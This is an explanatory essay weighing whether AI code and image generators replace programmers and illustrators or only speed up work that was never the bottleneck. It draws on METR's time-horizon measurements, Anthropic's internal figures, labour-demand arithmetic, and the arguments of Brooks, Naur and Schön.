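# Do AI code and image generators replace workers, or do they address the wrong problem?

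## What the tools produce, and how a job differs from its tasks

AI code and image generators turn written requests into software or pictures. They came into wide use in the early 2020s, and they now do in minutes work that used to take programmers, illustrators and designers hours or days. Some people expect the tools to replace these workers. Others think the tools only speed up work that was never the hard part of the job, so people will still be needed. They disagree partly about what the tools can do and partly about what a job consists of.

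### Code generators

A code generator runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Code suits such a model well. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a study of firms that bought a code generator, gives three reasons: code follows strict rules, the public internet holds a huge number of examples, and automated tests can show whether a program works.

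Line completion was the first of these tools to catch on. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where many programmers store and share their code, previewed its Copilot in June 2021. As a programmer types, Copilot suggests the next line or the rest of a function (a small, named piece of a program), and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. In one example from *Your AI pair programmer*, GitHub's 2022 product page for Copilot, the programmer supplies a name, `parse_expenses`, and a short instruction to read a list of expenses, return the date, value and currency of each, and skip any line that starts with a hash sign. Copilot writes the rest, about ten lines of code. GitHub warned on the same page that Copilot did not test its suggestions and that some would not work. The `parse_expenses` function, for instance, stops with an error if the list contains a blank line.

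Chat came next, with ChatGPT in November 2022 and later a chat window inside Copilot. Suppose the programmer runs `parse_expenses` on a real file and gets an error message that Python, the programming language, expected three values and found one. The programmer pastes the message and the function into the chat and asks what went wrong. The chatbot typically answers that a blank line has no date, value or currency to read, and writes a corrected version that skips blank lines. The programmer still has to copy the new version into place and run it.

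Agents remove that last step. A coding agent opens the files, writes the code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. In March 2026 a developer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a team of agents a one-line request: "Build a fully featured DAW in the browser using the Web Audio API." (A DAW, or digital audio workstation, is a program for composing, recording and mixing music.) One agent expanded the request into a full specification, a second built the program, and a third clicked through it as a user would and reported faults. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The program had a working mixer and a timeline for arranging a song, and the developer made a short piece of music by asking for it. But the third agent found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button lit up without capturing any sound. The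 developer judged the program far from professional quality.

Newer products are designed for longer projects. In November, Shao (2026) reported in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* on a tool that manages teams of agents for days or weeks. When asked for an Android version of an iPhone app, a Devin Bot divides the work among other agents, then updates the Android version as the iPhone version changes. According to Cognition, which sells the tool, the Bot contacts a person when it gets stuck or needs a decision.

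*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, a 2026 paper on managing AI-assisted programming, also divides the tools into completion, chat and agents. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, recognise only two generations, distinguished by who runs the code. With completion and chat, the programmer reads, places and runs everything the model proposes. An agent runs the code itself, while the programmer says what to build and checks the result. Quispe and Xu date the arrival of such agents in the mass market to between November 2024 and May 2025, so a study that ends in 2024 measures a different kind of tool from the one programmers use now.

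### Image generators

An image generator works from a written description, existing pictures, or both. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people were making more than 3 billion pictures a week with the company's models in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the figure at 4 billion two months later.

The simplest use of an image generator is to make a new picture from a sentence or two. The generator can also edit an existing picture, for instance by replacing the product, the background or a line of text in an advertisement without altering the rest. It can show the subject of a reference photograph in another setting or style, or turn a rough sketch into a complete image. It can also lay out a poster or flyer once the user fills in a template with the information to convey.

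In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, gave the model a line chart and the instruction "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully". The model returned the chart with a cartoon raccoon in front of it, in glasses and a white lab coat, chin in hand, at a desk with a mug, some printed charts and a stack of books with legible titles. It filled in dozens of small details that Willison hadn't asked for and that an illustrator would otherwise have chosen, but Willison made the larger decision to add a raccoon.

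### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is one piece of work, such as writing a function or drawing a book cover. A job is the set of tasks that an employer or client pays one person to do. Writing code is only one task in a programmer's job. According to Raymond and Dillon, a change to a program at a large company reaches users only after colleagues have reviewed it, automated tests have confirmed that it works with the existing system, and a scan has checked it for security holes. Before any of that, somebody has to decide that the change is worth making. An illustrator likewise reads a brief, agrees on a direction with the client, draws, and redraws when the client changes their mind.

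Economists call a tool a substitute for a worker if it lowers demand for that worker's labour, and a complement if it raises that demand. The same tool can be either. In a hypothetical team of ten programmers who spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, a tool that halves the writing time cuts the labour needed for each piece of software by 20 per cent. If customers want only as much software as before, the firm needs eight programmers. If they want 25 per cent more, it needs all ten, and if they want 50 per cent more, it has to hire two. A firm can also move tasks between roles, as Raymond and Dillon note, so that demand falls for one kind of programmer but not for another.

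This arithmetic also explains why exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a tool could help with, is a poor guide to job losses. Counted in hours, the invented team's exposure is 40 per cent whether it ends up with eight, ten or twelve people. High exposure means a job is likely to change, but we can't tell from it how much more software or illustration people will buy once the price falls, or what the worker will do with the hours saved.

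Many researchers measure a tool's effect on jobs with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that has the tool with the change over the same months in a similar group that does not have it yet. If hiring fell by 10 per cent at firms with the tool and by 6 per cent at firms still waiting for it, researchers would attribute the extra four percentage points to the tool, assuming a weak economy would have hit both groups alike. The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool, so Raymond and Dillon compared firms by the date of a contract review that GitHub had scheduled before it launched Copilot for companies.

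### Tacit knowledge

Some tasks are hard to hand over to another person or a machine because the person who does them cannot explain how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain what they recognised. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can be written down in a manual.

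The expenses function gives a small example from programming. An experienced programmer who reads it may notice the trouble with blank lines, and may also notice that it stores money in a number format that cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly, so errors can build up in long sums. Both faults are easy to describe once spotted, but the programmer would struggle to write down why those lines looked suspicious, or how to tell which fault will matter in this company's accounts.

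Claude's web pages worked but looked bland, so the developer at Anthropic tried to define good design taste with four criteria: whether the page is coherent, whether it shows original choices, whether the spacing, type and colour are competent, and whether people can use it. One agent designed a page and another scored it against the criteria, and they repeated this for five to fifteen rounds. On a website for an imaginary Dutch art museum, the agents refined a dark, conventional page for nine rounds, then replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery with pictures on the walls and doorways between the rooms. The scores generally rose from round to round, but the developer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, so the criteria captured only part of the developer's taste.

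How much tacit knowledge protects workers is disputed. *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)*, a commentary from the American research institute Brookings, argues that AI can use such knowledge only after someone has put it into words. This is too strong as a general rule about machines. Software learned to recognise faces, the skill in the example above, from large numbers of photographs, without anyone explaining how people do it. A model trained on millions of programs and pictures may have absorbed some professional judgement in the same way, but it cannot have learned what left no trace in them, such as a client's unspoken dislike of green.

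### Two meanings of "the wrong problem"

Critics who say the tools address the wrong problem may be making either of two claims, and evidence for one does not support the other.

One complaint is about bottlenecks, the steps that limit how much a whole process can produce, however fast the other steps are. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) gives the example of an agent that produces ten plausible changes to a program every hour, which makes reviewers' attention the scarce resource. If reviewers can check three changes an hour, only three reach users, and a faster agent only lengthens the queue. The invented team of ten would then save its hours of typing but ship hardly any more software.

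The limit may also lie earlier, in deciding what to build. In January 2026 Willison (2026) reproduced a post by Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, about a system for coordinating agents that teams there had been trying to build since the year before. Dogan gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a three-paragraph description of the problem, and in an hour had a rough equivalent of what the teams had built. Dogan also mentioned that there were several ways to design the system and that not everyone at Google agreed on one. Even if an agent can write any of these versions in an hour, the company still has to decide which one it should want. Dogan had also known the problem for a long time, which helped in describing it briefly and judging the result.

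The other complaint is that the tools take over the part of the work that people would rather keep. An illustrator who took up the trade to draw may end up correcting generated hands and answering emails, and a programmer who liked writing code may spend the day reading generated code. GitHub sold Copilot in 2022 on the opposite promise, that it would take over the repetitive code and leave people more time for what matters. That was a fair description of a tool that filled in ten routine lines, but it fits less well now that an agent can write the whole program.

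The two complaints have different consequences for jobs. If the tools speed up a step that was never the bottleneck, employers still need roughly as many workers as before. A tool that takes away the pleasant part of a job may be extremely productive and may also replace the worker.

### Three positions and five questions

The replacement view holds that clients and employers pay for finished code and pictures, and will pay fewer people once machines can supply them cheaply. The "wrong problem" view, in its bottleneck form, holds that the expensive part was always understanding what is needed, fitting it to its surroundings and answering for the result, and that people still do this work. A third view is that the outcome depends on whether a firm can cheaply separate the automated task from the rest of the job. If it can, it needs less of the worker's labor. Economists call a job a strong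 bundle when its tasks have to stay with one worker.

Five questions of fact divide them:

- Where does the time go? If programmers spend most of the week writing code, a tool that writes it threatens far more of the job than if they spend most of it in meetings, reviews and investigation.
- Does output rise? Faster coding that never shows up as more finished software would point to a bottleneck somewhere else.
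- Can the tools take over judgement? The "wrong problem" view needs some part of understanding and context to stay with people, and agents already do some of the planning and checking.
- What has happened to programmers' hiring, employment and pay since the tools arrived?
- What has happened to illustrators and designers, many of whom sell single pictures to clients and have no wider job for the tool to leave standing?

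## The case that the tools replace workers

People who expect replacement mostly argue from what they have seen the tools do. Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant. On 9 February 2026, Shumer posted an essay that has reportedly had more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," wrote Shumer (2026) in *Something big is happening in AI*, the version that Fortune published two days later. Shumer describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and comes back to find it done. An agent has written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and changed whatever did not work well. A couple of months earlier, Shumer still had to guide the model and edit its work. Shumer concludes that AI is "a general substitute for cognitive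 work", and that in the medium term nothing people do on a computer is safe.

Some leaders of AI companies have made similar forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He sounded more hopeful in May 2026, when he said that once AI has automated 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, a University of Toronto economist who quotes the remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, takes Amodei to mean that the last tenth could grow to fill the working day. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark expects something harsher. In *Import AI 464*, a newsletter issue from July 2026, he predicts that "extremely person-light AI-heavy (or person-nil) organizations" will take over parts of the economy. Shumer, Amodei and Clark all sell AI products, so they see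 early what the tools can do, but they also gain when other people believe in the tools.

None of them sets out a full argument, but the reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. Machine learning picks up skills from examples and feedback, so a skill can be automated even if nobody can write it down as rules.
2. The length and difficulty of the work that AI finishes without help are rising fast.
3. Clients and employers pay for a result and care little how it came about.
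4. Even if some judgement has to come from people, far fewer people can supply it.

The evidence on what the tools can do is much stronger than the evidence on what employers will do about it.

### Learning skills that nobody can write down

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer writes. For most of the history of computing, this protected jobs that depended on tacit knowledge from automation, because nobody could write the rules for them.

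A language model, by contrast, first learns from examples. During training it predicts the next piece of a text, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment that makes the right continuation more likely. For example, experienced programmers may tend to store sums of money as whole pennies, which avoids the rounding errors in the expenses function described earlier. A model that predicts their code well has to reproduce this habit, even though few of them explain it in their code.

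The model then learns from feedback, through reinforcement learning. It attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, for instance by running tests on the code, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Scoring only requires recognising success, not knowing how to achieve it. This gets around much of Polanyi's difficulty, since people who cannot explain a skill can often tell when somebody has used it well. An art director who cannot define a good book cover can still pick the better of two, and thousands of such picks can train a model.

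Shumer thinks the results are already visible. In the original post, he wrote that a new model had "something that felt, for the first time, like judgment", and then compared that quality to taste.

How well reinforcement learning works depends on how good the score is. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report by MIT Technology Review that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a direction for research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, tried some tasks of this kind in November 2026. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring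 philosophical arguments.

So the argument defeats the claim that machines cannot acquire tacit knowledge, but they may acquire some kinds more slowly than others. A test suite can check a function in seconds, but it may take three years of maintenance to find out whether a program's overall design was sound, and by then so much else has changed that it is hard to say which decision was the mistake.

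Defenders of the replacement view can reply that this kind of feedback is merely slower to collect, and that every correction a programmer makes to an agent's work adds to it. They can also cite *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of the November tests, which reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. In TasteVal, another 2026 test, a model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did.

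### How long a task the tools can finish

The best-known evidence of a trend is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

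`p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)`

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, an agent succeeds on half of the two-hour tasks, four-fifths of the half-hour tasks and a fifth of the eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but that doesn't mean it had a 50% chance of solving every task of roughly that length. It always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

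The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, which means the horizon grows three- to fourfold a year. By May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added longer tasks, and in November Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks. If horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

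People who expect replacement often rely on this extrapolation. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople reposting the chart to suggest that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

Predictions that the trend would slow have done badly so far. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revised a forecast in early 2026 after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though it was reliable on only four. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run), which would take a person weeks or months. The researcher concluded that agents were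 unlikely to still be failing half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and METR's 27-hour figure confirmed this.

Two statistical checks support the growth trend more strongly than the exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reading of 27 hours could mean anywhere from 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI models as 30-minute ones, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early progress less impressive, but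 all the growth since March 2025 is in the harder range.

The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR cautions that most jobs are messier, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

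At METR's current pace, the 33-fold gap would close in about 18 months, because growing 33-fold takes about five doublings of 3.6 months each. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. This argument fails if performance on real work improves more slowly than performance on tests. Naam reports that it does, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing far more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. Five months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern holds, test results will become less and less informative about jobs.

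### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic may be the best place to look for AI replacing programmers, since it employs many of them and has its own models early. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, an October 2026 article on the news site Infobae, takes its headline figure from the company's securities filing. According to the filing, the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was also more than 45 times the 2024 level.

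The share of code that AI writes can rise without any human work disappearing. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900, the agent's share is 90 per cent, but the programmer is typing as much as before. Anthropic's engineers probably do type less, since they increasingly direct agents and review their code. But directing and reviewing are also work, which the share of code doesn't measure.

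Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer to the work itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the company was using its product to assess its product. It says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures. Even if the estimate is accurate, leading a quarter of the work is a long way from writing nine-tenths of the code. People who expect replacement would say that the steep rise over six months matters more than the level.

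*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, an outside group, assessed the company's overall pace by studying about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the acceleration came from AI. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

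Engineers each produced 45 times as much code, while progress only about doubled. The two figures have different baselines, so the comparison is rough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the gain in labour is much larger than a doubling of progress suggests. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding those methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the labour. Doubling the speed then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out first, so Cotra roughly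 guesses that doubling overall progress takes ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve times.

If Cotra is right, AI is already doing the equivalent of most of the research labour at Anthropic, as the replacement view predicts. But in the same calculation, a tenfold gain in labour produces only a twofold gain in progress, because computing power for experiments is scarce. This is strong support for critics who argue that bottlenecks limit the gains from AI.

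### Paying for the result

A company that orders an app or a publisher that orders a cover wants a usable product. If a machine can make one to an acceptable standard for a few dollars, the buyer has little reason to pay a person to make it by hand.

The word "acceptable" is the weak point, because somebody has to check that the result is good enough. Shumer reports that the finished app is "usually perfect", but a month after the essay, the Anthropic developer described earlier got a music program whose record button lit up without capturing any sound. A client who cannot spot such a fault is also paying for assurance that the program works, and for someone to call if it doesn't. This assurance matters less for a cover, which the publisher can judge by looking, than for accounting software, which may be wrong for months before anyone notices.

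Shumer accepts part of this and lists work that will take longer to displace: jobs built on years of trust, jobs that need a physical presence, jobs in heavily regulated industries, and roles in which a licensed person has to sign off and take legal responsibility. But Shumer argues that these protections only delay displacement.

Employers may also be slow to adopt a capable tool. In *Will AI replace coders*, Vredenburgh and Wong (2026) object that Shumer infers what will happen to work from what a model can do. They compare AI with virtual reality, which technology leaders once promoted as the future of the office. Most employers never adopted it widely, partly because the headsets were expensive and awkward, the returns were unclear, and the equipment fitted badly with existing systems. The comparison is weaker for code than for most other work, because a coding agent works on the files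 a company already has and, according to Shumer, a basic subscription costs $20 a month. Vredenburgh and Wong also expect massive disruption to coders' jobs. Their objection is stronger against Shumer's further claim that law, medicine and accounting will follow in the same way.

### How many people the remaining work needs

As with the hypothetical team of ten programmers, saving labour doesn't eliminate jobs if buyers want enough extra work. If the tools do half the hours in a job, buyers have to want twice as much work to keep everyone employed. If the tools do 90 per cent, buyers have to want ten times as much, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. In general, if the tools do a share a of the work, the quantity sold has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − a).

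Amodei's hopeful remark and the earlier warning can therefore both start from the same technical forecast. If sales grow tenfold, everyone keeps a job and works full time on the tenth of the work left to people. If sales only double, the employer needs one worker in five.

Shumer's essay doesn't address this question. *Something Big Is Happening, And Something Big Is Missing* (2026) accepts Shumer's account of how fast the tools are improving but objects that the essay models displacement without growth in demand. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, also agree that AI can do long and complex tasks at record speed, but reject most of what Shumer concludes from it. Like exposure, a model's abilities don't indicate demand elasticity, which is how much more people buy when the price falls.

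Those who expect replacement can answer that more demand for software need not mean more demand for programmers. If customers want ten times as much software and machines can do even the last tenth of the work, machines will fill the extra orders. Shumer makes this point about retraining, arguing that AI is also improving at whatever new skill a displaced worker takes up. Clark, reacting to rising scores on the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on freelance projects, grants that people will invent new tasks and use AI themselves. But he bets that AI is gaining economically useful abilities faster than people are finding new advantages over it.

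The strongest part of the case is that, as the human share of the work approaches zero, demand would have to grow without limit to keep everyone employed. This depends on that share continuing to shrink. If it settles at a tenth because some judgement or responsibility has to stay with people, tenfold growth in demand is enough, which is at least conceivable for cheap software.

A large gain in labour need not shrink a workforce. In Cotra's calculation, the number of human researchers at Anthropic still grows at about its old rate, despite an uplift of perhaps tenfold. But Anthropic is racing other laboratories and can use almost any amount of extra research, while a firm that maintains a payroll system can use only so much extra work.

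Newcomers and freelancers face a greater risk of replacement than established staff. METR describes its time horizons as closer to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do than to what someone who already knows the project could do. This seriously limits their use for comparing agents with senior programmers. But a junior programmer in the first month, or an illustrator taking a single commission from a stranger, has little more background knowledge than the agent does. Amodei's 2025 forecast was also about entry-level jobs.

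## The case that the tools address the wrong problem

Many critics of the replacement view accept that AI writes code quickly but deny that writing code was ever the hard part of making software. The computer scientists Fred Brooks and Peter Naur wrote the two classic statements of this argument in the mid-1980s, decades before language models. Designers make a similar argument, that people draw partly to find out what they are trying to make.

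### Essential and accidental difficulty

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided the difficulties of programming into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as a clumsy programming language or a long wait for results. Essential difficulties belong to the software itself. A payroll program, for example, has to handle overtime, sick pay, tax codes and people who change jobs mid-month, and each of these can affect the others. Whatever the programming language, somebody has to decide what should happen in every combination. Brooks thought these decisions, rather than writing the code, were the hard part of building software.

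He gave four reasons to expect essential difficulty to last. Programmers merge any two parts of a program that are alike, so a bigger program has more parts that differ from each other. Software has to fit institutions and other systems whose rules are often arbitrary because different people made them at different times. Users, laws and machines keep changing, and successful programs have to change with them. And software has no shape in space, so nobody can check it against a single drawing, as an architect and a client can check a building against a floor plan.

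Earlier inventions had brought large gains. Most observers thought high-level languages, which spare programmers from handling the machine's bits and registers, had made them at least five times as productive. But Brooks argued that these inventions had removed accidental difficulty, and that less of it now remained. If accidental work takes 90 of every 100 hours, a tool that eliminates it leaves 10 hours of work and makes the programmer ten times as productive. If it takes 50, the same tool only doubles output. A tenfold gain from removing accidental work alone was therefore possible only if that work filled at least nine-tenths of the programmer's time, and Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of it.

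AI was already among the proposed remedies. Brooks thought that expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, could give beginners the accumulated wisdom of the best programmers. He was more doubtful about "automatic programming", in which a computer writes a program from a statement of the problem. He quoted another computer scientist, David Parnas, who argued that people usually have to specify how to solve the problem as well. Brooks also didn't expect much from mathematical proofs that a program is correct, because a proof can only establish that the program meets its specification, and writing a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the work.

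According to Brooks, clients cannot supply a full specification because they don't know what they want and usually don't know which questions they need to answer. He thought it impossible to specify a modern program fully before building and trying some versions of it, so he recommended prototyping quickly and growing software a piece at a time.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Brooks's point about nine-tenths is a special case of a general formula. If coding takes a share p of the time and a tool makes it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

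`1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)`

When a tool speeds up coding, the rest of the work still takes as long as before. Suppose coding takes 30 per cent of the time and becomes five times as fast. Then 100 hours of work shrink to 70 + 6 = 76, a speed-up of 1.32 times. If coding became instant, 70 hours would remain, a speed-up of 1.43 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent coding | Speed-up if coding is 5 times as fast | Speed-up if coding is instant |
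|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 30 per cent | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| Half | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Nine-tenths | 3.57 | 10.00 |

Measured shares of time spent coding differ widely from study to study. The figure of one-sixth comes from Brooks, who advised managers to schedule five-sixths of the time for things other than coding, according to *Let's talk about LLMs*, a 2026 post by a web developer. The developer accepts Brooks's argument and would be surprised if removing all the remaining accidental difficulty even doubled productivity in many mature kinds of programming.

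The post also borrows an example from the chief executive of Tailscale, a software company. Claude writes a code change in 3 minutes instead of 30, but a colleague still takes five hours to review it, so the total time falls only from 330 minutes to 303.

The formula assumes that the tool doesn't change how long the other steps take. They may take longer, since somebody has to understand code that nobody on the team wrote. *The Specification Paradox* (2026), an academic paper that applies Brooks's argument to language models, warns that checking, integrating and maintaining generated code may offset part of the gain. In the example where coding is 30 per cent of the work, the gain disappears if the other work takes about a third longer.

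### The program as its programmers' understanding

Naur (1985) made a stronger claim than Brooks. In *Programming as Theory Building*, he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program's text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of a task can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

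In Naur's main example, one group of programmers, A, had written a compiler, and another, B, wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B had the annotated program, a long written discussion of the design, and A's personal advice. Even so, A saw at once that several of B's major proposals for adding the new features made no use of facilities already built into the compiler, and instead added patches that would have ruined its simplicity. A suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

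Naur described a program as dead once the team that understood it had broken up, even if it still ran. He argued that a new team could not recover that understanding from the documents alone, and would often do better to throw the program away and solve the problem afresh. He concluded that programmers are not replaceable parts of a production line, and should have permanent positions like those of engineers and lawyers.

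Recent writers apply the same idea to AI. *Code Digital Twin* (2025), a research paper on large company systems, points out that the reasons behind a design often exist only in developers' experience or in informal notes, where language models cannot reliably recover them. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that code is a by-product of reaching clarity, and that people who hand over their understanding to AI cannot properly own the result. Ewerlöf allows three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: trial versions, software for personal use, and cyberattacks, where someone else bears the risk.

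Naur thought documents could not convey programmers' theory of a program, for two reasons. The first was that the theory depends on seeing similarities that no set of rules can capture, which matters less now that machines learn from examples. The second was that the text leaves out what the programmers know about the world around the program, and a model still cannot learn what nobody recorded.

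The compiler story supports this less clearly than Naur thought. The documents discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked, so the trouble was at least partly that B's programmers didn't use what they had read. A coding agent can search all the documents before every change, so it might have done better than B, but it would still have lacked anything that group A never wrote down.

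Agents also make Naur's advice to start afresh much easier to follow, but having an agent write the replacement may defeat the purpose. Naur wanted the new team to solve the problem again so that its members would come to understand it. If nobody studies the program the agent writes, it is already dead in Naur's sense.

### Drawing as a way of finding the problem

Brooks and Naur wrote about software, but Donald Schön, who spent years observing architects and other professionals, found something similar in design. In *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*, Schön and Wiggins (1992) describe a first-year architecture student they call Petra, who is designing a school. Petra has drawn six separate classrooms and finds them "too small in scale to do much with", so she redraws them as three L-shapes. In the new drawing, she notices that each L puts two neighbouring grades together, which suits her ideas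 about education, and that the layout creates a space that could serve as a home base. She had not been aiming for either. She would now hesitate to make any change that spoiled the home base, so the drawing has changed what she is trying to achieve.

Schön and Wiggins call this cycle seeing, moving and seeing again. Designers need it because they cannot foresee everything a change will affect, and because they recognise more in a drawing than they could have specified beforehand. Schön said in an interview, "There is no direct path between the designer's intention and the outcome" (Schön and Bennett, 1996, *Reflective Conversation with Materials*).

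Design theorist Horst Rittel and urban planner Melvin Webber made a related argument about public policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called some problems "wicked" because nobody can state them fully in advance. Someone who sees poverty as a lack of jobs will describe a different problem from someone who sees it as a lack of schooling, and each description already implies a solution. Wicked problems also have no natural end, so planners stop when they run out of time or money. Their solutions can be judged better or worse, but not simply correct.

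A publisher commissioning a book cover may ask for something "warm but serious" and discover only from the sketches what that means. On this view, an image generator that turns the first request into a finished picture does so before the publisher has worked out what it wants.

But generators can also produce sketches. An illustrator who makes twenty rough versions, notices something unexpected in one and changes the brief is doing much the same as Petra. Rittel and Webber were also thinking of plans such as motorways, which nobody can build just to see how they turn out. It is easy to make a picture for that reason, and it gets easier as pictures get cheaper.

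Schön saw software help and hinder this process at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineering students used a program called Growltiger to draw a bridge, put a load on it and watch it bend. The results often surprised them, for instance when a structure became stiffer as they took material away, and they went back to their equations to find out why. A tutoring program by the same teacher, McCavity, mostly bored them, and they found ways to make it do their homework. The evidence comes from interviews and observations, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a fast tool can improve people's judgement if it shows them the consequences of their own choices. A generator that makes the choices for them may teach them less.

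### Deciding, executing and delivering

The best-known current version of this argument comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) compares software work to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to build, the middle is designing and coding it, and the bottom is delivering the result, which includes testing it, fitting it into existing systems, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. They argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer but left the other two largely unchanged. The outer layers also require a deep understanding of the program and the business, which takes time to build.

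According to Fortune (2026), Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that execution had only ever been about a third of the job. If so, even instant execution would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan also thinks the work around execution is growing, because projects are easier to start when building takes less effort.

Most arguments of this kind rest on what AI does badly now, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that better models will not remove the outer layers. They accept that AI will take over more decisions. They argue, however, that once every company can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. Software keeps growing more complex, and they see no limit to this process.

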